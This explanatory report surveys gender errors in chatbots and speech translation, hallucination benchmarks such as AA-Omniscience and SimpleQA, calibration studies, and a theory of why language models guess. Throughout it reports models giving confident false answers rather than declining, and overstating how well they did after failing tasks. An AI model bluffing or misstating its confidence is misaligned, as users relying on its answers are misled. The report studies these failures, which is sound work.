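*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of mistake. The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and altered each one to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. The researchers gave both versions of each riddle to nine models, ten times each. The models were right on 84.9% of the genuine riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants were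 right on 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones.

When the models got an altered riddle wrong, 90.8% of the errors came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. To test whether memorization was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to get the altered version right. The table shows the results for five of the models.

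| Model | Right on genuine riddles | Right on altered riddles | Originals reproduced almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 50% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the same share of the riddles, but Gemini did far better on the altered versions. Memorising a text therefore doesn't force a model to give the memorised answer. Something else, perhaps a difference in post-training, must have helped Gemini respond to the text it was given.

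The test probably makes the models look worse than they would in careful use. The researchers didn't use extended reasoning for any of them, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Some altered riddles are also odd questions, such as what to call a fly with wings, where a person might well suspect a joke. However, the researchers accepted unexpected answers if they were logically valid.

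The surgeon riddle wasn't among the 30 pairs, so the study supports the memory explanation for gender switching only indirectly. Memory of one text is also unlikely to explain many errors in everyday use, because few emails or medical notes closely resemble a famous riddle.

### Does post-training overcorrect?

Models make the same kind of mistake on the cowboy riddle, where gender plays no part. The answer "the mother" therefore doesn't have to come from developers training models too hard against the assumption that surgeons are men. But there are other reasons to ask whether post-training corrects some gender errors and creates others.

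AI Snake Oil argues that post-training changes what a model writes without removing the associations it has learned. Developers then have to suppress each harmful result separately, which the post compares to whack-a-mole. When ChatGPT was first released, it refused to answer questions about hiring scientists on the basis of race and gender, but it would write code that rated scientists by race and gender if a user asked. OpenAI soon fixed this.

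GPT-4 failed about a quarter of the WinoBias sentences that went against the stereotype, even though the sentences were public and, according to AI Snake Oil, it had probably seen all of them in training. OpenAI may not have tried to fix this failure yet, or its attempt may not have worked. Either way, the result doesn't show that post-training fixes the failures that benchmarks measure. If developers mainly fixed those failures, models should do well on famous tests and badly on similar tasks that nobody measures.

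The best-known evidence for overcorrection comes from stories. In *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, Spillner asked GPT-3.5 for stories about a day in the life of people in 66 jobs. Human participants had earlier rated half of the jobs as stereotypically male and half as stereotypically female. The prompts didn't specify a gender, so no answer was wrong, but the stories show which gender the model tended to choose.

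In a balanced sample of 27 stories per job, the main character was a woman in 1,171 stories and a man in 609. At least 80% of the doctors, lawyers, dentists, research scientists and astronauts were women. Bankers, chefs, pilots and professors were split fairly evenly between women and men. But most of the carpenters and butchers were men, and almost everyone in the stereotypically female jobs was a woman.

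A general correction against stereotypes would have produced more male nurses and more female carpenters. Spillner's results look more like a special effort to show women in prestigious jobs. They also don't show that women had taken over the stereotypically male jobs as a group. That half of the list had 33 jobs and so 891 stories. If every story about a stereotypically female job had a woman as its main character, the other half would have had

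$$1171 - 891 = 280$$

women, or 31%. The true figure must be slightly higher, because a few of the stereotypically female jobs had some men. Men still had most of the stereotypically male jobs, despite the reversal for doctors and lawyers.

Post-training could have caused this pattern, for example if human raters preferred stories about women scientists. Pretraining could also have caused it, because fiction and educational writing may include many stories about women who become doctors or astronauts, and GPT-3.5 may have imitated them when asked for a short story. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the same model's stories before and after post-training. Spillner tested only the finished chatbot, so the study can't show that overcorrection caused the reversed stereotype it found.

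Later models also sometimes favour women, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in Shan and colleagues' occupation task, but the direction varies between models. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed gender differences in opposite directions on an index of inclusivity, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 showed no significant difference. If models only reproduced the same stereotypes from similar training data, they should all lean the same way, so developers' choices may matter a great deal. Those choices include which pretraining data to use as well as how to do post-training.

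### When the right gender doesn't reach the page

Researchers can use speech translation to check whether information that enters a model also affects its output, which helps them find where an error arises. The English sentence "I was born" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, but a French translation normally has to use *né* for a man or *née* for a woman. If the rest of the sentence gives no clue, the only evidence is the speaker's voice. Researchers who study these systems don't recommend relying on voices, because they aren't a reliable guide to gender, especially for transgender people and children.

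In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) first studied a traditional system, in which an encoder turns the recording into internal activity and a decoder uses this activity to write the translation. They trained a probe to predict the speaker's gender from the encoder's output, and compared its predictions with the pronouns speakers gave for themselves. The probe scored about 95 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy that gives men and women equal weight. But the translations used the right gender for only 79% of the words that referred to women, compared with 92% for men.

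Most of these errors must therefore have arisen after the encoder. When the probe was right and the translation was wrong, the system used a masculine form for a woman 104 times and a feminine form for a man only 10 times. One woman described herself as a researcher and a professor, and the Italian translation called her *ricercatrice*, which is feminine, and then *professore*, which is masculine. The system used the right gender for the first word, so it can't have lost the information altogether. Fucci and colleagues suggest that stereotypes about professions influenced some of these errors.

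Two newer systems failed for a different reason. SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot use an adapter to connect a speech encoder to a model that translates text. The probe scored about 90 for ZeroSwot before the adapter but only 61 after it. For SeamlessM4T, the score fell from 68 to 54, little better than guessing. SeamlessM4T used the right gender for 14% of the words about women and 90% of those about men. Both systems lost much of the information about gender before it reached the part that writes the translation, so retraining that part alone wouldn't bring it back.

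Probes can find information that the model itself doesn't use, and this weakness also affects the probes researchers use to detect whether an answer is true. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, therefore intervened in the traditional system. They first replaced the encoder's output with zeros, so that the decoder received nothing from the recording. The decoder then gave masculine forms an average probability of 74% to 81%, depending on the language. Masculine forms made up 68% to 71% of the same words in the training data, so the decoder exaggerated the imbalance.

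The speaker's voice could override this preference. In one example, a woman said she had "become" something, which in Italian is *diventata* for a woman and *diventato* for a man. Without the recording, the decoder favoured the masculine form by 85% to 15%. With the recording, the system gave the feminine form a probability of 99%.

Conti and colleagues then hid the parts of each recording that most affected the choice of gender. This changed 52% to 67% of the feminine forms to masculine, but only 19% to 25% of the masculine forms to feminine. The system needed evidence from the voice to write a feminine form, but often wrote a masculine one without it. The word "I" was often the most important part of the recording, presumably because it connects the voice to the person the sentence describes.

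The system seems to have learned a broad preference for masculine forms, which the voice could override. It hadn't simply learned the more common gender for each word, since 173 of the 197 feminine forms it produced in Spanish were less common in the training data than their masculine equivalents. This weakens the idea that every such error comes from a separate stereotype about a job, though stereotypes may still add to the preference.

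These translation systems differ from chatbots, so the results may not transfer directly. But there are signs that text models can also have the right gender available and write the wrong one. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) found that, in two small models, the units most closely tied to gendered or neutral language were concentrated in the first one to three layers. Something else could still influence the choice in the many layers that follow.

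Trinley and colleagues found more direct evidence by switching off attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, they identified one head that helped to copy recent pronouns. Switching it off raised accuracy on 50 test examples from 46% to 90%. The model could already find the right pronoun in most of these texts, but the copying interfered.

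## How often do chatbots state false things with confidence?

Chatbots have no single error rate. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 2%. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the same model a rate of 51%. Both figures can be right because the result depends on which questions the testers ask, whether the model may search the web, whether it may decline to answer, and which total the testers divide the errors by.

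### Why the rates differ so much

Monperrus (2026) checked what 29 models wrote about Monperrus's own life and found no false statements from the GPT-5 family or Gemini 2.5 Flash. But on AA-Omniscience, a test of specialist knowledge, GPT-5 answered about half of the questions incorrectly. One person's biography is a narrow subject, and a model may avoid errors about it by writing little.

Search also changes the task. A model that looks up the population of London only has to copy the figure correctly, while a model without search has to produce it from memory. A model with search still needs memory to interpret the question, because if it misinterprets an acronym, it will search for the wrong thing.

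Developers' own figures can also change. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement from the day of the launch. The early copies gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy from about two hours later gave 2% and 9.4%, which lowered Astra's rate from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate, and it kept changing the hallucination figure afterwards. Reclassifying two answers in a hundred is enough to halve a rate of about 4%.

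### How AA-Omniscience separates ignorance from bluffing

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 6,000 questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An AI agent wrote them from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. It also changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020, so that only one answer would fit.

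The models have no search tools or documents, and they are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each answer as right, partly right, wrong or declined. For example, one question is about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong. A reply that the model can't be certain without a reliable source counts as declining.

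If $c$ answers are correct, $p$ partly correct and $i$ incorrect, and the model declines $d$ questions, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+d} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+d}$$

The hallucination rate leaves out questions that the model answered correctly. It therefore measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give a correct one, not how often its users receive false answers. The test's overall score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

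Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic has since followed with Fable 5.2, shows how the figures fit together. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, got 67.2% right and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Out of 100 questions, it therefore declined 6.6 and failed to give a fully correct answer to 32.8. The number of wrong answers was

$$0.726 \times 32.8 \approx 23.8$$

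which leaves 2.4 partly right. In round numbers, Fable 5.1 got 67 right, 24 wrong and 2 partly right, and declined 7. Its index should be 67.2 − 23.8, or about 43, and that is the score on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from the same period.

About a quarter of Fable 5.1's answers were false; its hallucination rate of 73% is not a share of all its answers. The false answers were serious failures because the instructions told the model to answer only if it was confident. However, the test doesn't record tone, so it counts a wrong answer with a mild warning the same as one without.

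### Knowing more and bluffing more

Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model Artificial Analysis had tested at the time, but it was more likely than its predecessor, Fable 5, to answer wrongly rather than decline to answer. Fable 5 answered 65.4% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 63.6%, which works out to 22.0 wrong answers per 100 questions. Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per 100, so its index score was the same.

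The same calculation works for other models. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives the figures for Gemini 3 Pro, and an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis gives those for GPT-5.5. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports results on the new set. The table shows the outcomes per 100 questions. The number of wrong answers is calculated from each model's accuracy and either its hallucination rate or its index. Rows may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

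| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 41 | 6 | 88% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 26% |
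| Claude Fable 5.1, new questions | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, new questions | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate on the original questions, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. It declined often, but it answered so few questions correctly that it should have declined even more. Jackson and colleagues fairly call it more reliable than models of similar accuracy, but when it does give an answer, that answer deserves less trust than one from Fable 5.1. On one leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and an index of zero, and that index would have put it fourth of the 36 models in the original study.

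Gemini 4 Carbon is a better example of restraint, because it also knows a lot. Compared with Fable 5.1, it gave about 9 fewer right answers per 100 and 17 fewer wrong ones. Which model is more useful depends on what a wrong answer costs. If a wrong answer does $k$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful when

$$68 - 22k = 59 - 5k \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \approx 0.53$$

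Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That could be true for someone looking for leads to check, but hardly for someone looking up a drug dose. The index weights the harm and the good equally ($k = 1$), so Gemini scores higher on it.

Bluffing isn't closely tied to general ability either. In the 2025 results, the open-weight models MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis' tests of general ability but badly on AA-Omniscience, because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older open-weight model with weaker general abilities, had a better AA-Omniscience index than the newer Kimi K2 Thinking. The best model also varied by subject, and models from three developers led the six fields.

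### The trend since 2025

The highest index score rose from 4.8 in the original study to 13 for Gemini 3 Pro, then to 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43 for Claude Fable 5. Most of the early gain came from knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro was 14 percentage points more accurate than the previous leader, but when it didn't know an answer, it gave a wrong one as often as Google's earlier models had. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on a later leaderboard, but it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 86% of the questions it didn't get right. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Fable 5's record score to its accuracy rather than to a low hallucination rate.

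Some developers have since made their models bluff less. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% while accuracy rose by 4 points. OpenAI can't have achieved this just by making the model decline to answer more often, since that would have lowered accuracy. Google's change was larger. Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, and another version, Gemini 4 Carbon, has the highest index on the new questions, 54.

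Anthropic's models show no such steady decline. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the test, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. The rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was similar in kind. Opus 5.5 has since scored 48 on the new questions, two points above Fable 5.1.

The last column of the table probably matters most to users. In 2025, about half of the answers leading models gave to these questions were wrong, compared with about a quarter for Fable 5.1, although it still usually makes something up when it doesn't know. False answers have become rarer mainly because models know more, so users who ask about something obscure benefit less than the averages suggest.

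Small changes in a model's score over time may not reflect any change in the model. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 53% at its release and 56% on a later leaderboard, though the questions were supposedly the same. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade answers in its wider set of tests in August 2026, scores rose slightly on the affected tests. A score can also describe a service rather than a single model. Anthropic's system passes requests it flags as safety risks to an older model, so when Fable 5 was tested on AA-Omniscience, Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions.

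Memorised test questions seem to be a smaller worry. Artificial Analysis has published some of its questions, and developers could have trained models on them, by accident or on purpose. But across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

The comparisons between models are much more informative than the absolute rates. Jackson and colleagues removed questions that were easy for leading models, and the company later did so again. The rate of 24 wrong answers in 100 therefore comes from models answering, without search, questions that only an expert could answer, and it is weak evidence of the error rate in ordinary chats.

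### How sure do models say they are?

AA-Omniscience records whether a model answered but not how confident it said it was. Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked chatbots directly how confident they were, in a 2025 study in *Memory & Cognition*. According to Bittel's article for the university, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, people and four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) estimated how well they would do on a task, did it, and then estimated how well they had done. The tasks were to answer trivia questions, predict the results of American football games and the Academy Awards, and identify hand-drawn pictures in a game like Pictionary.

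People and chatbots had similar success rates on the tasks, and both tended to be overconfident beforehand. Afterwards, people adjusted their estimates. In Cash's example, someone who expects 18 right answers and gets 15 will typically guess 16 afterwards. The chatbots, if anything, became more overconfident.

Gemini's attempt at the drawing game was the extreme case. It predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 drawings, identified 0.93 on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40. As a calibration gap, that is

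$$\frac{10.03-0.93}{20} \approx 46\% \quad\text{before and}\quad \frac{14.40-0.93}{20} \approx 67\% \quad\text{after}$$

ChatGPT-4 did about as well as people on the same game, with 12.5 drawings, and Sonnet was generally less overconfident than the other chatbots. Gemini's results are therefore not typical of chatbots, but they show that a model can fail almost completely at a task without the failure affecting its later estimate of how well it did.

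One plausible reason is that people remember struggling. A chatbot produces its estimate by continuing a conversation that contains its earlier guesses, and a wild guess at a drawing may look the same in that text as a good one.

For some tasks, such as predicting the Academy Awards or identifying a drawing, a chatbot couldn't look up the answer. Danny Oppenheimer, one of the researchers, says that a chatbot asked for the population of London would have searched the web and been both right and well calibrated. The researchers collected their data over two years, while the companies updated the models. Overconfidence persisted across several versions, but many of those are now old.

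Evidence on newer models points the same way. As the first section mentioned, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in a 2026 audit, on answers of which about 82% were right. Even if it had been 100% confident in every right answer, its wrong answers must have averaged

$$\frac{0.98-0.82}{0.18} \approx 89\%$$

This fits the same model's hallucination rate of 92% on AA-Omniscience, since it rarely declined to answer and rarely expressed much doubt.

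Cash recommends asking a chatbot how confident it is when the answer matters, because low confidence is a good sign that the answer can't be trusted. That seems right, but high confidence from a model like GPT-5.6 Sol gives a user little reason to skip checking.

Overconfidence also affects judgements that have no standard answer to check against. Anthropic had teams of experts test Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, on difficult scientific work. Anthropic's report, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It overestimated how new small variations on existing work were, and it cited literature that was only loosely relevant. A user would find such errors harder to catch than a wrong date, because checking them requires knowing the field.

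### What happens when people use assistants?

Most benchmark questions have one short answer, but audits of assistants that people already use look at whole answers, often with the product's own search switched on. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested how AI assistants handle news in several languages and regions. According to Voronoi, a website for data graphics, the assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of cases. In an earlier BBC study, summarised by Bittel, more than half of the answers about news had "significant issues", including factual errors, misattributed sources, and missing or misleading context.

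These categories are much broader than confident error. An assistant that credits a true report to the wrong newspaper has made an error about its sources, and one that leaves out context can mislead a reader without writing a single false sentence. Long answers also have more chances to go wrong. Suppose that each answer contains ten statements and that each statement has a 6% chance of a problem, independently of the others. Then

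$$1 - 0.94^{10} \approx 0.46$$

so 46% of the answers would have at least one problem even though 94% of the statements had none. The real errors are unlikely to be independent, but the example shows why a reader shouldn't take the 45% to mean that almost half of what assistants write about the news is false.

Voronoi presents the result of the broadcasters' news audit alongside accuracy and hallucination rates from Artificial Analysis, and wrongly describes those rates as what users encounter in real-world use. The rates come from AA-Omniscience, where models can't use search and the questions are chosen for their difficulty. The news audit is much closer to ordinary use.

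This kind of audit has limits that the benchmark avoids. If an assistant gets a story wrong, an auditor who sees only the answer often can't tell whether the search found a bad article or the model misread a good one. The difference between the BBC's figure and the later 45% is also weak evidence of progress, since the two tests covered different languages and regions. The percentages also don't show how a hurried human summariser would have done under the same rules. These tests cover only news, but Bittel also mentions a 2024 study in which language models gave incorrect information in 69% to 88% of legal queries.

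Omissions are particularly easy to miss. Axios describes a study at the Yale School of Medicine in which first-year students revised their own clinical notes using AI-generated drafts. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long a patient had had symptoms. A count of false statements would not include these omissions, though a doctor might need the missing details. The students' notes generally stayed as good as before, which suggests that the drafts did little harm when someone who knew the patient's story revised them.

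Such checking often fails. In May 2026 the *New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. Axios also cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who didn't check AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. If models become so accurate that checking rarely finds anything, people may check even less and miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

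## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

In May 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers. They told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang use this example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an OpenAI preprint from September 2025. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*. They argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. The claim about pretraining rests on a theorem about a simplified kind of model. Most tests do reward guessing,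 but there is less evidence that this is why chatbots guess.

### Writing true statements is harder than recognising them

Kalai and colleagues prove that any language model can also be used to classify statements as valid or invalid. A model that would do this badly must also make errors when it writes.

The classifier in the proof faces a pile of statements. Half come from the training text, which the theory assumes to be free of errors, and half are random plausible errors. The language model gives each statement a probability. If there are $|E|$ possible errors, the classifier accepts a statement when its probability is above $1/|E|$ and rejects it otherwise. For a model that answers questions, the result (Theorem 1 in the preprint) is

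$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the pretrained model writes an error, and err<sub>iiv</sub> (for "is it valid?") is the share of the pile that the classifier gets wrong. The fraction is the largest number of valid answers that any question $c$ has, $|V_c|$, divided by the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, $|E_c|$. It is small when every question has far more wrong answers than right ones, as with dates. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the shares of the model's output and of the training text that the classifier would accept.

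The 2 comes from the fact that errors make up only half of the pile. Suppose the classifier accepts 10% of all possible errors. Each accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model writes one of them more than 10% of the time, but accepting them adds just 5 percentage points to the classifier's error rate.

Now suppose the classifier instead rejects 10% of the training text, which also adds 5 points. If the model is calibrated, about 10% of its own output falls below the threshold too. Little of that output can be valid, because there are few valid statements and each has a very low probability. The rest must be errors.

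Birthdays show how tight the bound can be. Take people whose birthdays the model has never seen, and suppose the training text always answers such questions with a date. With nothing to go on, the model can at best give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It is wrong about all the valid statements and right about all the errors, which makes err<sub>iiv</sub> 50%. The model is calibrated, so $\delta$ is 0, and

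$$\text{err} \ge 2 \times 0.5 - \frac{1}{364} - 0 \approx 99.7\%$$

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

Spelling follows patterns that a classifier can learn, so the theorem allows a model to spell almost perfectly. OpenAI similarly points out that a program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled photos, but it can't learn to work out a pet's birthday from a photo, however many it is trained on.

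### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will be asked about a birthday it has never seen. Suppose the training text contains many statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. They call this 20% the singleton rate. If you removed one of the statements at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining text didn't contain that person's birthday. A new question is much like the removed statement, so about 20% of new questions will concern birthdays the model has never seen, and a calibrated model will get nearly all of those wrong.

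This reasoning underlies the claim that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of them wrong. The errors don't have to fall on the birthdays that appeared once, which are used to estimate how many never appeared. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can bring its error rate down to about the singleton rate. It could do this by remembering every birthday it saw and guessing the rest. Einstein's birthday appears so often that models seldom get it wrong.

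The exact bound has more corrections. With $N$ training examples and a singleton rate of sr, it holds with at least 99% probability that

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

For birthdays, the first correction is about half a percentage point. The second is large unless there is a great deal of training data. For a calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% with a million examples and at least 18.0% with a hundred million. An estimate of 20% is therefore reasonable for a model trained on much of the web, but for a small collection the theorem does not guarantee a rate close to that.

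Simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) support the relationship. False statements rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once. Giving extra weight in training to 312 examples, about 6% of the collection, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its rate of false statements. The theorem allows for this, since greater miscalibration ($\delta$) lowers the minimum error rate.

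The result for facts without patterns first appeared in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't cover questions or replies such as "I don't know". As *Innovation* (2026) points out, one version of the 2023 bound becomes uninformative once the training collection is large enough. The version that avoids this also assumes that all unseen statements have the same expected probability.

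The 2023 theory also assumed that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for scientific claims. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption for a limited set of plausible conjectures. If half of the conjectures a model proposes are true, it makes one discovery for every false statement. In experiments with chemical formulas and DNA sequences, models made more discoveries when their training data contained more facts that appeared only once. A model that only repeated statements it had seen in training would make fewer false statements but none of these discoveries.

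### Are false statements inevitable?

Vempala and the study's OpenAI co-authors seem to disagree about whether hallucinations are inevitable. In Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, from November 2026, Vempala says they are, because models are calibrated to a limited dataset. OpenAI's summary of the study lists this as a common misconception, because a model can decline to answer.

Both statements can be true, because they describe different models. The theorem applies to a pretrained model that reproduces the patterns of its training text. If questions about birthdays are nearly always followed by dates in that text, a calibrated model will nearly always give a date too. A model that answered every such question with "I don't know" would make no errors. But the classifier would accept all of its output and none of the dates in the training text, so $\delta$ would be 1 and the bound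 would no longer imply any errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It never makes anything up, but it isn't a calibrated model of language.

Pretraining pushes models towards calibration in this sense. The usual training objective penalises a model for giving a low probability to the text that comes next. If $\delta$ were not zero, the model could reduce its penalty by making all the statements above the threshold a little more or less likely. Training that works well should therefore keep $\delta$ small. The theorem explains where guesses come from, but not why finished chatbots still make them, because developers change the model in post-training.

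The theory also explains less about mistakes that missing data can't account for. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The question contained all the information needed to answer it. Kalai and colleagues attributed the errors to a poor model for the task. Language models read tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than letters, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted correctly by spelling the word out.

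Another of their examples concerns gender. Models from the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from the previous two would have had only "out of" to go on when continuing both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time if the two openings are equally common. Today's models can use the whole sentence but still sometimes copy the wrong person's pronoun. The theorem implies that a model that makes those errors would also be a poor classifier, but it doesn't explain why the model is poor. Finding the cause takes experiments like the ones on copying and stereotypes described earlier.

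### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, including MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, but its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing a false statement.

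The reward for guessing depends on the question. Random guesses on four-option questions earn 25 points per 100 questions, while random guesses at 4,326 birthdays would earn about 12 points in total. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that the argument that scoring rewards guessing is stronger for multiple-choice tests than for open questions. On open questions, guessing raises the score mainly when a model has partly learned the answer.

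Ranking models by accuracy alone can be misleading, as results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduces the test, which grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible while not attempting those it isn't confident about. OpenAI compares two of its own models on the test. For every 100 questions, o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong and declined 1, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong and declined 52. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but it attempted 51 more questions and got only 2 more right and 49 more wrong.

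A combined score can reduce the problem without removing it. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* lists an F-score among the measures for these tests. It is the harmonic mean of two figures, the share of all questions that a model gets right and the share of its attempts that are right. With $n$ questions, $a$ attempts and $c$ right answers,

$$F = \frac{2c}{n+a}$$

which gives 0.30 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 0.24 for o4-mini. The more careful model now wins. But one more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is above $F/2$. For gpt-5-thinking-mini that is only 15%, so the F-score still rewards answers that are probably wrong.

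OpenAI concedes that tests don't directly cause false statements, but *The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes two ways test scores can affect a model's behaviour. Developers choose which models to release partly by their scores, and they also use test-like questions in training. In one common training method, called GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. On school mathematics problems, an answer without the right number scores zero, so "I don't know" can never score above the average, and it scores below it whenever another answer in the group is right.

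### Penalties and open rubrics

Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ points, a right one still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A guess then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With $L = 3$, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. At 80%, a guess earns $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average, while at 70% it loses 0.2. (The preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

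The table applies four penalties to OpenAI's SimpleQA figures.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more likely to be right than | gpt-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions | o4-mini, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −212 | −651 |

Even a penalty of 0.05 would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1, both models do worse than one that declines every question. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody told the models about any penalty, and they might have answered differently if someone had.

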